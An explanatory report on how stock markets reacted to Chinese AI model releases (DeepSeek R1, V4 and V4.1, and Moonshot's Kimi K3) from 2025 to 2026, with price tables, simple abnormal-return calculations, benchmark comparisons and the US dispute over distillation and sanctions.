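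OpenAI reacted within days. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (Mercer, Spillard and Martin, 2025) reports that OpenAI had cut its prices twice by early February. On 29 January OpenAI suggested that DeepSeek might have improperly trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models, a technique called distillation. This was still unconfirmed when the paper was published. On 31 January OpenAI released a smaller reasoning model, o3-mini. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" in keeping its models closed.

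The investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked the United States in 1957. Nassim Taleb, who writes about rare and extreme events, told Bloomberg that later falls could be two or three times as large (Fortune, 2025). Analysts at the investment research company Morningstar were calmer and kept their estimate of Nvidia's fair value at $130 a share, above Monday's close of $118.42, because they doubted that the big cloud companies would pause their plans.

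On *All-In*, David Sacks, then the White House's head of AI and cryptocurrency policy, said that R1 was competing with a model OpenAI had released months before, and that it was too early to call advanced AI models a commodity. Australia banned DeepSeek's products from its federal government systems on 4 February 2025. In the US Congress, members of both parties proposed a law in June 2025 to keep AI from China and other adversaries out of federal agencies, but according to Taboga it had still not passed in August 2026.

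### What happened to Nvidia and to AI spending

Nvidia's shares rose 8.8% on Tuesday 28 January, according to Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update* for that day. That recovered about 43% of Monday's loss. By Thursday, Meta's shares were 6.1% above their level before the fall. Sherwood News' *Despite DeepSeek, the AI energy trade is alive and well* (2025) found that the power companies Constellation and Vistra were still the two best performers in the S&P 500 for January because of their gains earlier in the month.

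Nvidia's shares rose 58% in the year after the sell-off, Reinicke reported for Bloomberg in *Nvidia's rally shows DeepSeek fears were unfounded a year later*. If that rise is measured from Monday's close, the shares were about 31% above their price before the fall. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the original response a "massive overreaction".

AI capital spending rose as well. In January 2026 analysts expected Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet to spend about $475 billion on capital investments that year, Reinicke reports. Nvidia's quarterly revenue grew from $44 billion in the three months to April 2025 to $82 billion a year later, according to Taboga, who calls this the Jevons paradox in practice. Use of AI also grew fast. Weekly traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace for many companies' models, rose from 0.53 trillion tokens in January 2025 to 58 trillion in July 2026,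 though some of that growth reflects OpenRouter's rising popularity.

Cheap models may not have caused the boom in spending. Reasoning models added to demand for computing, and, according to a commentary published by Tufts University, developers also kept getting better results from larger training runs. Spending might have risen as much or more without DeepSeek. The immediate fear in January 2025, that the big technology companies would cut their orders for chips, proved wrong. By early 2026, Reinicke writes, investors were instead worried that those companies might build too much, and that OpenAI could not pay for more than $1 trillion of promised infrastructure.

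## April 2026: the preview of DeepSeek's V4 series

DeepSeek previewed its V4 series on Friday 24 April 2026, fifteen months after R1. The S&P 500 and the Nasdaq closed at record highs that day, although some commentators had warned of another sell-off.

### Waiting for a second shock

Warnings about V4 began months before anyone outside DeepSeek could try it. Early in 2026 Wilkins, in *American AI Industry Trembles as Deepseek Prepares to Release New Model*, relayed a CNBC report that V4 was probably imminent and wrote that the Nasdaq could be in for "a major upset". More money was at stake than in 2025, because Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google were likely to spend another $650 billion on AI in 2026. ITPro's *DeepSeek rocked Silicon Valley in January 2025* also expected DeepSeek to cause disruption again. In February Michael Burry, whose bet against American mortgages featured in *The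 Big Short*, shared an analysis that predicted trouble for shares lifted by the data-centre boom, according to Wallstreetcn's *"The Big Short" predicts another "DeepSeek Impact"* (2026).

The article by Wilkins quotes nobody in the American AI industry, although its headline refers to the industry trembling. Wilkins argues that DeepSeek caused a crash the year before and might cause another with V4.

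The Japanese bank Nomura disagreed, writing on 10 February that V4 was unlikely to bring back the panic over demand for computing, according to iTiger's *DeepSeek's New Model Approaches Release*. Two days later, *A year on from DeepSeek shock* (Baptista, 2026) reported that DeepSeek's Chinese rivals were preparing a flurry of cheap models. V4 arrived about ten weeks after the mid-February release Nomura had expected, so investors had plenty of time to think about what another cheap Chinese model would mean.

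### What DeepSeek released

DeepSeek previewed two open-weight mixture-of-experts models. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them on each token, while V4-Flash has 284 billion and uses 13 billion. Both can handle a million tokens at once. Muller (2026) explained in *China's DeepSeek launches preview of new AI model* that calling them previews meant DeepSeek could use customers' feedback before finalising them.

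The main technical advance was in handling long texts. V4 compresses its stored record of earlier text, called the cache, in two ways. Some layers compress it moderately and use only the most relevant entries, while others compress it much more heavily and use all the entries that remain. According to the technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), with a million tokens of text V4-Pro needs 27% of the computation per token and 10% of the cache memory that DeepSeek's previous model, V3.2, needed. For V4-Flash, the figures are 10% and 7%.

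Those savings are just the kind of evidence that worried investors in January 2025. Training was another matter. A common approximation is that pretraining takes six calculations per active parameter per token. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens, so:

**6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ calculations**

The same formula gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ for V3, which had 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. V4-Pro therefore took roughly three times as much computing to pretrain as V3, the model behind the $5.6 million headlines. V4-Pro also came without a startling cost figure, and The National's *Will DeepSeek's new AI model crash Nvidia's $5tn party?* (2026) noted that it was unclear how much DeepSeek had spent.

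According to *DeepSeek unveils its newest model at rock-bottom prices* (Gordon, 2026), V4-Pro cost $3.48 per million output tokens and V4-Flash $0.28, while OpenAI charged $30 and Anthropic $25. That made V4-Pro about seven times cheaper than Anthropic's model for output, not the 50 times that The National reported. Huawei announced "full support" for V4 on its Ascend chips the same day. DeepSeek expected to cut V4-Pro's price later in the year, once Huawei was making more of its new Ascend 950.

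### Three to six months behind

DeepSeek acknowledged in its technical report that V4-Pro fell "marginally short" of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and that this suggested it trailed the most advanced models by "approximately 3 to 6 months".

The estimate covers only standard reasoning tests, with V4-Pro at its highest reasoning setting, which uses more tokens and so costs more per answer. On those tests V4-Pro beat GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, both released in late 2025, so the estimate looks about right. On agent tasks, DeepSeek's internal evaluation put V4-Pro above Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and close to Opus 4.5. The leaders were also advancing, with OpenAI releasing GPT-5.5 that same week and Anthropic already testing its Mythos model with selected companies.

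Developers usually publicise the comparisons they win. The Next Web's *DeepSeek returns with V4-Pro and V4-Flash, a year after its 'Sputnik moment'* called the admission either unusually honest or a way to keep expectations low before others tested the model.

Outside opinion was mixed. Trivium China wrote in *DeepSeek's latest model underwhelms* (2026) that V4 had "landed flat" and was clearly behind the leading American models and not obviously ahead of the best Chinese ones. Lian Jye Su, chief analyst at the research firm Omdia, told the Associated Press, in a report carried by Newsday, that V4 looked "very competitive" with its American rivals. The Council on Foreign Relations suggested that V4 might not have to outperform its rivals to matter geopolitically.

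### How markets moved

DeepSeek released V4 on a Friday during the Asian trading day, so New York had a full session to react before the weekend. The table shows the main indexes on that Friday and the following Monday. Friday's figures come from Choe's *Intel's blowout quarter just sparked its best day since 1987* (2026) and RTHK's *HK stocks edge higher, buoyed by DeepSeek* (2026). Monday's come from the Associated Press's *How major US stock indexes fared Monday 4/27/2026* (2026) and RTHK's *HK stocks end in red despite gains by tech plays* (2026).

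| Index | 24 April 2026 | 27 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | +0.8% | +0.1% |
| Nasdaq Composite | +1.6% | +0.2% |
| Hang Seng (Hong Kong) | +0.2% | −0.2% |
| Shanghai Composite | −0.3% | +0.2% |
| CSI Semiconductor (Chinese chip companies) | +1.8% | +6% |
| Kospi (South Korea) | 0.0% | +2.2% |

Nvidia's shares rose more than 4% on the Friday, according to an essay by Weijin (2026). They closed at a record $208.26, which valued the company at $5.06 trillion. With the beta of 2 assumed earlier, Nvidia's abnormal return is at least 4% − (2 × 0.8%) = 2.4%.

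Nvidia's shares rose about as much as the rest of its industry, so their gain doesn't mean investors welcomed V4. The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which tracks chip companies listed in the United States, rose 4.3%, according to Reuters' *South Korean shares hit record as chipmakers rally ahead of earnings* (2026). The big news in New York was Intel, whose shares jumped 23.6% after it reported strong results and said AI was increasing the need for its chips.

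Intel's results could have hidden a small negative effect of V4, but hardly a large one. If V4 had lowered Nvidia's shares by even 4%, about a quarter of their fall after R1, they would have risen more than 8% without it, nearly twice as much as the chip index.

The clearest reactions were in Hong Kong. The chipmaker SMIC, which makes Huawei's Ascend chips, rose 10% on Friday, and Hua Hong, another chipmaker, rose 15%, because investors expected V4 to run on Chinese chips. Samsung Electronics fell 2.2% and SK Hynix 0.2% in Seoul that day, so the gains were not part of a general rise in Asian chip shares. *South Korean Shares Extend Record Rally* (Trading Economics, 2026) attributed the Seoul losses to profit-taking and a fall on Wall Street the night before.

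MiniMax and Knowledge Atlas, two Chinese AI developers that compete with DeepSeek, each lost more than 9% in Hong Kong on Friday. On Monday, MiniMax fell another 3.5% and Knowledge Atlas another 2.2%, according to AASTOCKS. Their closest American equivalents, OpenAI and Anthropic, had no publicly traded shares in April, so New York may have been calm partly because investors couldn't sell shares in either company.

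Shares in the memory-chip maker SK Hynix rose 5.7% on Monday to a record high, which suggests that investors did not see V4's smaller cache as bad news for memory.

American AI shares fell on Tuesday 28 April. The Nasdaq lost 0.9%, and Nvidia and Broadcom pulled the market down most, according to KRMG's *How major US stock indexes fared Tuesday 4/28/2026* (2026). Investors had reacted late to R1, but by that Tuesday they had known about V4 for two sessions, and the drop was less than a third of the Nasdaq's fall in January 2025.

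### Why the reaction was small

Su argued that V4 "followed a rather predictable path" and that share prices already reflected the prospect of new competitors. Baptista quoted the remark in a Reuters report on 27 April, and a similar one from Alfredo Montufar-Helu of the consultancy Ankura China Advisors, who said the "wow factor" had come a year earlier. The long wait for V4 supports their view, as does the ranking by Artificial Analysis, which placed V4-Pro among the leading open-weight models but not clearly ahead of the others.

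Familiarity can't be the whole explanation, though, because Kimi K3, another open-weight Chinese model, caused real concern in Silicon Valley only three months later. Share prices move when a release differs from what investors expected. V4 met expectations on price and, if Trivium China is right, fell short of them on quality.

DeepSeek's admitted lag of three to six months fits this account. Alex Platt of the investment firm D.A. Davidson told CNBC, in a report reposted by Vietnam Star, that before R1 the common view was that China was 9 to 12 months behind. R1 upset that view. Investors then spent a year getting used to a small gap, so the lag DeepSeek admitted did not unsettle them.

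Baptista also reports that high American valuations contributed to the 2025 shock and that the conditions behind it were "no longer present". That is doubtful for valuations, because the S&P 500 had just gained nearly 13% in under a month and Nvidia was worth more than ever. Profits had grown too, so shares were not necessarily more expensive relative to earnings, but they still had room to fall.

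Investors' experience after R1 is a better explanation. Brian Colello, an analyst at Morningstar, told CNBC that despite the fears after R1, "we saw no slowdown in spending in 2025". Investors who sold Nvidia after R1 had missed a large recovery. There was also new evidence of demand in April. Gordon reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were raising prices and limiting use because they had so many customers, and Intel's results on the day of the release also suggested strong demand. A more efficient model is less of a threat to chipmakers when demand for computing exceeds supply.

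Weijin offers a different reason, that the Chinese and American AI industries had grown apart, with China's built around low cost and America's around the most capable models. The rise in SMIC's and Hua Hong's shares is consistent with this. But Chinese chipmakers would gain from a model designed for Chinese chips even if the two industries were closely linked, so the share prices don't show whether the industries had grown apart.

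### Prices from May to August

Within days of launching V4-Pro, DeepSeek cut the model's price by 75% as a promotion and cut the price of cached input by 90% across all its models, according to Parameter. Together, the cuts lowered V4-Pro's cached input price by 97.5%, from $0.145 per million tokens to $0.003625. The promotion was due to end on 31 May, but DeepSeek kept the lower prices, as VibecodedThis (2026) reported in *DeepSeek's V4-Pro Discount Is Now the Official Price*.

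On 13 August the company reversed course and announced higher prices, with a surcharge for busy hours, to take effect three days later. The table shows what a million output tokens cost at each stage. The August figures come from *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times* (Rai, 2026).

| Period | V4-Pro | V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Launch, 24 April | $3.48 | $0.28 |
| After the promotion began | $0.87 | $0.28 |
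| From 16 August, off-peak | $1.98 | $0.66 |
| From 16 August, peak | $3.96 | $1.32 |

Peak prices rose more than fourfold and off-peak prices a little more than twofold. For V4-Pro, much of the increase reversed the earlier discount. Its peak price was only 14% above the launch price, and its off-peak price was still 43% below it. V4-Flash output had never been discounted, so its customers faced a real increase.

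DeepSeek said the change would "allocate resources more reasonably" by encouraging customers to move work to quieter hours. This suggests that demand had outgrown DeepSeek's computing capacity, as optimists about chip demand would predict. But DeepSeek also had other reasons to charge more, because it was raising money and preparing to list its shares. Rai pointed out that Liang would have to consider investors' expectations for the first time.

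In under four months, V4-Pro's output price fell by three-quarters and then more than quadrupled at peak times, while the basic design stayed the same. Price can therefore be a poor guide to computing costs. An estimate of how many chips the world would need based on the May price would have been badly wrong.

Even after the increase, V4-Pro was far cheaper than the best American models. Anthropic charged $50 per million output tokens for Fable 5, nearly 13 times V4-Pro's peak price and 25 times its off-peak price. Rai reports that DeepSeek's pricing had prompted talk of a "death zone", in which models that cost more or do less would lose their customers, and had raised questions about OpenAI's and Anthropic's plans to go public. In April, such questions had barely affected the American market.

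V4-Pro left preview on the day DeepSeek announced the increase. *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813* (Willison, 2026) reports that customers could already use the finished version through OpenRouter on 12 August, before any obvious announcement. The parameters followed as an 893 GB download. By 24 August Nvidia was offering the model on its developer website (Nvidia, *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813*, 2026).

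## July 2026: Moonshot's Kimi K3 and the fall in technology shares

Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, released Kimi K3 on Thursday 16 July 2026, twelve weeks after DeepSeek previewed V4. This time markets fell hard, with the Nasdaq down almost 3% over two days by Friday's close and shares in Taiwan down 6.5% in one day. Gordon (2026) acknowledged in *Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock* that chip shares were already falling, but thought K3 had made the fall worse.

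### GLM-5.2 and the fall in June

Investors had been through something similar three weeks earlier, after the Chinese developer Zhipu released an open-weight model named GLM-5.2. Zhipu is also called Z.ai, and its shares trade in Hong Kong as Knowledge Atlas. According to Wallstreetcn, Christopher Wood of Jefferies told clients on 25 June that the past week had been another "DeepSeek moment". He relayed an industry source's view that GLM-5.2 performed almost as well as Anthropic's models at a quarter of the cost per token.

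The immediate trigger was probably a report that OpenAI might delay its initial public offering. On Friday 26 June, Micron fell more than 7% during trading, and AMD and Intel fell more than 4%. Oracle had lost 19% in five trading days. The wider American market barely moved, with the Nasdaq closing 0.2% lower, according to KRMG's *How major US stock indexes fared Friday 6/26/2026* (2026), but share indexes in South Korea and Japan fell sharply.

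Traders at Morgan Stanley thought customers still wanted as much AI but were reconsidering how much to pay for it. That would hurt sellers of expensive models more than chipmakers. Jefferies saw a risk for cloud companies too, because businesses might move their AI work from rented servers to their own if cheap models also protected private data well.

### What Moonshot released

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than any earlier open-weight model. It is a mixture of experts that uses 16 of its 896 selectable experts for each token, and SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* puts its active parameters at 104 billion. K3 therefore uses about twice as much computation per token as DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

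K3 also needs a lot of hardware. At four bits per parameter, the format Moonshot chose, it takes up about 1.4 TB, roughly the memory of ten Nvidia H200 chips. Moonshot recommends running it on linked systems of at least 64 AI chips. Ji and Pedone's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* cites Max Weinbach, an analyst at Creative Strategies, who said K3 runs well only on Nvidia racks that cost $4 million to $6 million each. He said K3 "doesn't really change anything" about the economics of computing.

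K3 was expensive for a Chinese model. Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens, while Fortune (2026) lists $4.40 for GLM-5.2, $0.87 for DeepSeek's V4 and $50 for Anthropic's Fable 5. K3's price advantage over American models looks smaller per finished task. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis measured K3's cost at about $0.94 per task, half that of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 but close to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

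So K3 gave investors little reason to expect that AI would need fewer chips. Ji and Pedone describe the market as reacting to a Chinese model that had achieved its results with less computing than American ones. Moonshot claimed about 2.5 times the "scaling efficiency" of its previous model, K2, but its announcement contains no training cost or chip count. O'Brien (2026) reports in *A Chinese Pink Floyd fan is giving Claude and Chat their own DeepSeek moment* that the company had not said what hardware it used either. The reaction to R1, by contrast, was based on a published figure, though many people misread it.

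### How close it came to American models

The scores below come from Moonshot AI's announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026). The office-work score is a rating like those used for chess players, and the other scores are percentages.

| Test | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 67.5 | 70.0 | 73.0 | 59.0 |
| BrowseComp (finding information online) | 91.2 | 88.0 | 90.4 | 84.3 |
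| GDPval-AA v2 (office work) | 1668 | 1760 | 1748 | 1600 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | 43.5 | 53.3 | 44.5 | 49.8 |

K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on six of the eight coding tests in Moonshot's full list, and Fable 5 on three. Moonshot still conceded that K3's overall performance "trails the most powerful proprietary models" and that there was a "noticeable gap in user experience". Some press reports were more favorable than Moonshot's own assessment. Gordon wrote that, according to Moonshot, K3 had "substantially outperformed" GPT-5.6 Sol, but Moonshot made that claim about one exercise, in which models rewrote low-level code to make it run faster on AI chips.

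A ranking by an outside company, Arena, attracted the most attention. Arena asks people to compare answers without knowing which model wrote them, and it placed K3 first for front-end coding, which means building what users see on a website. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) contrasted this with earlier estimates that China was six to twelve months behind. Gordon reports that many observers, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had expected a Chinese model close to the best American ones to take another six months.

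That surprise is the main difference between K3 and V4. Investors had awaited V4 for months, and DeepSeek itself said it was three to six months behind the leading models. K3 cost far more than V4, but it changed people's beliefs about how far ahead America was.

The best American models still led, though. A week after the release, the British and American governments' AI testing bodies published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The testers asked models to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. The most serious result was running code of the model's own choice, which the best models did on about 20 of the flaws and K3 on none. In a simulated attack on a company's network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. These results cover only hacking,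 and investors did not have them on 17 July. They fit the British institute's earlier estimate, cited by The Decoder, that open models trail by four to seven months.

### The falls of 16 and 17 July

The table combines Associated Press reports for Thursday and Friday, carried by Newsday (2026), with further Asian figures from WGAU's *Asian shares sink, with Tokyo down more than 5%* (2026).

| Share or index | Thursday 16 July | Friday 17 July |
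|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq Composite | −1.5%, to 25,881.95 | −1.4%, to 25,520.24 |
| S&P 500 | −0.5% | −1.0% |
| Nvidia | −2.4% | −2.2% |
| Kospi (South Korea) | −6.4% | holiday |
| TSMC, in Taiwan | +1.2% | −7.3% |
| Nikkei 225 (Japan) | −2.8% | −4.0% |
| Hang Seng (Hong Kong) | +1.3% | −2.0% |

South Korea's fall of more than 6% does not belong with the others. A CNN report, reposted by ChinaTechNews as *US stock futures, Asian markets down on concerns over Chinese AI advances* (2026), attributes both South Korea's fall and Taiwan's to K3. But Seoul's exchange did not open on Friday. Its 6.4% drop came on Thursday, and the Associated Press's report on that day's trading attributed it to losses at Samsung and SK Hynix and the Bank of Korea's first interest rate increase since 2023, without mentioning K3.

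Some investors in New York may have traded on news of K3 on Thursday, since Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) appeared that day. Semiconductor shares in the S&P 500 lost 4.3%, according to CommBank's *Wall Street falls as chip weakness offsets solid earnings* (2026). On Friday, the first full session after the release, the Nasdaq fell slightly less than it had the day before.

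Nvidia's shares did nothing remarkable that Friday. With the beta of 2 and alpha of zero assumed for R1, the abnormal return was:

**−2.2% − (2 × −1.0%) = −0.2%**

The same calculation gives −1.4% for Thursday and about −14% for the day of the R1 crash. Even without the market adjustment, Nvidia's fall on Friday was about an eighth of its fall in January 2025.

Companies that sell competing Chinese models fared much worse. Zhipu's shares fell 28.5% in Hong Kong on Friday. Even if they normally move twice as much as the Hang Seng, their abnormal return was about −24.5%. Quartz (2026) reported that MiniMax fell by as much as 16% during the day. Both companies' shares had fallen a little over 9% on the day of the V4 preview. Their customers could now choose a stronger Chinese model, and no other news that day explains such large losses as well.

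OpenAI and Anthropic still had no publicly traded shares, so Gordon points to SoftBank, the Japanese investment group that investors often treat as a stand-in for OpenAI. SoftBank fell 9%, but Japan's whole market fell 4% that day. If SoftBank has a beta of 2, meaning it tends to move twice as much as the market, its abnormal return would be only about −1%, too small to show what investors thought K3 would do to OpenAI.

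### What else was pushing shares down

AI shares had been swinging violently for weeks. Samsung fell 6.9% on 7 July, according to the Associated Press' *AI stocks resume their drops and drag markets lower worldwide* (2026). In roughly the two weeks before K3's release, the Kospi fell 8.9%, 7.8% and 5.3% on separate days, and it rose 6.2% the day before the release. Micron closed on Thursday about 30% below its late-June record but was still worth almost three times as much as at the start of the year, so investors with gains like that had good reason to sell at the first bad news.

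Edwards (2026), in *Tech stocks lead steep global sell-off as investors lose faith*, says disappointing investor calls from Netflix and the chipmaker TSMC also triggered Friday's fall. TSMC reported a big rise in profit on Thursday but also announced an extra $100 billion of spending on American factories. Gordon, writing for the same magazine on the same day, took TSMC's 7% fall as a sign of K3's effect. The share price alone doesn't show which of them was right. TSMC dominates Taiwan's index, so the cause of most of the index's 6.5% loss is also uncertain.

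Edwards also explains why South Korea's market moves so sharply. Samsung and SK Hynix make up half of the Kospi, and the country lets ordinary investors buy leveraged funds, which multiply a share's daily gains and losses. To keep that multiple steady, these funds generally have to buy after a rise and sell after a fall, which makes both moves bigger.

The war between the United States and Iran also put pressure on share prices. Oil had cost about $76 a barrel a week earlier, and it rose 4.6% on Friday to $88.10, which made higher interest rates more likely. But the yield on ten-year US government debt fell slightly that day, so worry about interest rates probably explains little of Friday's decline in shares.

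Two deeper worries are harder to separate from K3. One was that AI might never earn enough to justify the capital spent on it. Torsten Sløk, an economist at the investment firm Apollo, warned that price competition from Chinese and open-weight models could hold down revenue from AI. Cloud companies might then build fewer data centres, which Sløk thought could tip the American economy into recession. On this argument, K3 hurt technology shares by making an existing doubt more plausible.

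The other worry was circular financing, in which a supplier funds its own customers. Suppose Nvidia invests $10 billion in an AI developer that spends the money on Nvidia's chips. Nvidia records $10 billion of sales paid for with its own cash. The arrangement works if the developer eventually earns enough from its users to keep buying chips. A cheaper rival makes that less likely. If it doesn't earn enough, Nvidia's sales fall and its investment loses value. Goldman Sachs and Michael Burry had warned about such deals for months, according to the Chinese business news service 中新经纬's *便宜90%，美国企业偷偷换上中国大模型* (2026).

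Steve Hou, head of research at the data company Silicon Data, argued that K3 could therefore do more harm than R1. "We've built a whole lot more," Hou told Ji and Pedone. The two also cite a Morgan Stanley forecast that leading technology companies' AI investment could pass $1 trillion in 2027. The technology analyst Patrick Moorhead disagreed, calling the response an "overreaction shockingly similar" to the one after R1. Moorhead expected K3 to help parts of the AI industry while threatening the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic.

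The price movements support Moorhead more than Hou, at least for those two days. K3 clearly hurt its Chinese rivals and probably deepened a general fall in chip shares that had begun without it.

### The rest of July

Seoul's stock market first reacted to K3 on Monday 20 July, when the Kospi fell 4.5% while other markets were mixed, according to ABC News' *World shares are mixed and South Korea's Kospi drops 4.5%* (2026). The four drops already reported that month were all larger.

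Moonshot published K3's parameters on 27 July, as promised, according to SemiAnalysis. Fortune (2026) reports that markets were rising that morning on hopes of peace talks with Iran, with gains of about 1% in South Korea and in S&P 500 futures (contracts that indicate how shares will open). Few investors who still feared the model seem to have treated the release as a reason to sell.

After a day of calm, the Kospi fell about 11% on 28 July, more than on any day around the release of K3. Associated Press' *Asian shares slip and South Korea's Kospi index sinks 11%* (2026) attributes the heavy selling of chip shares to fears that the AI boom was a bubble. By 1 August, 中新经纬 was describing a week of panic selling in American and South Korean chip shares, despite enormous new supply deals between companies in the two countries.

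Wood's warning that cheap Chinese models could destroy a great deal of capital appeared on the day of the 11% fall. According to IANS, Wood also thought that share prices did not yet fully reflect China's progress, and that American companies were funding more of their AI investment with debt. Debt makes the investment riskier because a borrower owes interest whether or not the data centre makes money.

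Wood cited usage on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, as evidence of China's progress. The leading Chinese models there processed 36.39 trillion tokens in the week to 19 July, up from 4.37 trillion in late April, while the leading American models processed 7.39 trillion. OpenRouter attracts developers who compare models and prices, so its traffic probably exaggerates the Chinese share of overall AI use. Token counts also overstate China's share of revenue, since its models usually cost less per token.

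### The dispute over sanctions

David Sacks, who had stepped down as White House AI chief but still co-chaired the president's council of science advisers, saw K3 as an argument against regulation. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) quotes him complaining that America was "tying itself in knots" with bans on new data centres and a push for federal approval of models before release.

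On Wednesday 22 July the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable. According to Nextgov's *White House accuses Chinese AI developer of IP theft* (2026), Kratsios said Moonshot had built an internal platform that switched between ways of reaching American models to avoid detection. He also said the company had used Nvidia's advanced GB300 chips, probably obtained in Thailand. Anthropic's head of public policy, Sarah Heck, thanked Kratsios and called such distillation "industrial espionage". Moonshot did not respond to Nextgov's request for comment.

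The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, then threatened Chinese companies that covertly distil American models on a large scale, writing that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table". The Entity List is the US Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that adding Chinese AI developers to the list would effectively prevent Americans from accessing their models without a licence.

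Kratsios had been careful to praise open-weight models and what he called legitimate distillation, which produces smaller, more efficient models. The administration wanted to punish particular Chinese companies without restricting open-weight models, which many American businesses used. That is difficult because most leading open-weight models are Chinese.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposed a ban. The Next Web's *White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Anthropic’s Fable to build Kimi K3* summarises his position as embracing Chinese AI. Nvidia has a commercial interest in this, because companies that download a model as large as K3 need many chips to run it. On 24 July several American technology companies and institutions published a joint statement supporting open-weight models.

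Nearly 200 American start-ups also urged the government not to cut off their access to Chinese models. Suhail Doshi, founder of the AI infrastructure start-up Particle, predicted that a ban would put hundreds of companies out of business at once, according to 中新经纬. He argued that small companies would have to use Anthropic's expensive models instead. The number of signatures shows how much these start-ups had come to depend on cheap models, though they may well exaggerate the harm of losing them.

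On 27 July, China's Ministry of Commerce responded in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026) that the accusations lacked evidence and amounted to a double standard, because many American companies had distilled Chinese models. Ji and Pedone report one such case, in which the American developer Thinking Machines used outputs from Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.5 to train its new model, Inkling. The ministry cited the start-ups' appeal and promised "all measures necessary" to defend Chinese interests. K3's parameters were published the same day, so sanctions could still make it harder for American companies to do business with Moonshot but would not remove the copies people had already downloaded.

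## September and October 2026: how investors responded to DeepSeek's V4.1 models

V4.1-Flash probably contributed to a fall in the shares of South Korea's two big memory-chip makers in September. The October update had no visible effect on share prices, although AI shares fell heavily in the week before its release and again a few days after. Investors showed much more interest in DeepSeek itself, which raised about 100 billion yuan that autumn.

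### Samsung and SK Hynix in September

DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash on Thursday 10 September. In Seoul the next day, Samsung Electronics fell 3.53% and SK Hynix 2.21% (葉, 2026, *AI模型稱節省記憶體 三星、SK海力士股價應聲下跌*). Both companies make high-bandwidth memory, the fast, expensive memory placed next to an AI chip, and DeepSeek had said its new model needed less of it. Shares in the Taiwanese memory makers Nanya and Winbond also weakened (三立新聞網, *DeepSeek籌備上市！估值上看11兆 新模型嚇壞記憶體股*).

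These were small moves for such volatile shares. Taipei Times' *DeepSeek tests South Korean memory makers’ stocks with demand doubts* (2026), a Bloomberg report, notes that daily swings of 5% or more were still common for both Korean companies. South Korean retail investors had already sold about $10 billion of the two companies' shares that month. Other bad news that Friday included weak American technology shares, rising bond yields and higher oil prices.

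SK Hynix also fell less than Samsung, although it depends more on high-bandwidth memory. If fear of DeepSeek's design had been the main cause, SK Hynix would likely have fallen further than Samsung. The model was probably one of several reasons to sell that day.

### Does a smaller cache mean less memory?

The argument for selling starts with V4.1-Flash's cache, the model's stored record of earlier text, which is about a quarter of its previous size. A chip can therefore hold about four times as much text in the same space, so a company with the same customers can buy fewer chips, or chips with less memory. If other developers copy the design, Samsung and SK Hynix will sell less high-bandwidth memory or have to accept lower prices for it.

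The argument is weakest where it moves from the cache to memory as a whole. 三立新聞網 described the model as cutting the need for high-bandwidth memory to a quarter, but that figure applies only to the cache. The model's own parameters also take up fast memory, and 葉 reports that some in the industry thought investors had overlooked this. Suppose a data centre uses 600 GB for parameters and 400 GB for the cache. After the change it needs:

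**600 GB + (400 GB ÷ 4) = 700 GB**

That saves 30%, not 75%. The real proportions depend on how many people use the system and how long their documents are.

V4.1-Flash also has nearly twice as many parameters as V4-Flash, so customers who switch from the older model need more memory to hold them. Those who switch from V4-Pro, which is about three times the size of V4.1-Flash, need less. V4.1-Flash's large lookup table can be stored in a server's ordinary memory, but Samsung and SK Hynix make that too.

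The main reply to the sellers is that customers will use the freed memory. The data centre in the example would need 1,000 GB again if its customers kept four times as much text in the cache. That could happen quickly, because coding agents keep long records in the cache and DeepSeek had just made those records much cheaper to reread. Use of the leading Chinese models on OpenRouter had already risen more than eightfold between late April and mid-July. Some analysts also expected total memory demand to rise because cheaper inference makes it worthwhile for more companies to build AI into their products.

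Ha SeokKeun, chief investment officer of Eugene Asset Management, told Bloomberg that DeepSeek's model could increase worries about chip demand in the near term. But Ha expected new models from Meta and OpenAI to matter more because they would increase the use of AI.

Memory was scarce throughout this period. The research firm TrendForce had forecast that contract prices for ordinary memory would rise by 90% to 95% in the first quarter of 2026 and by another 58% to 63% in the second, tripling the price in six months. Developers had a strong reason to use less of it, so DeepSeek's design may be partly a result of the shortage.

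In a shortage, memory makers sell everything they can make. If a more efficient model lets one customer buy less, another who has been waiting buys the rest. The saving therefore shortens the queue first, and reduces the amount they sell only after the queue is gone.

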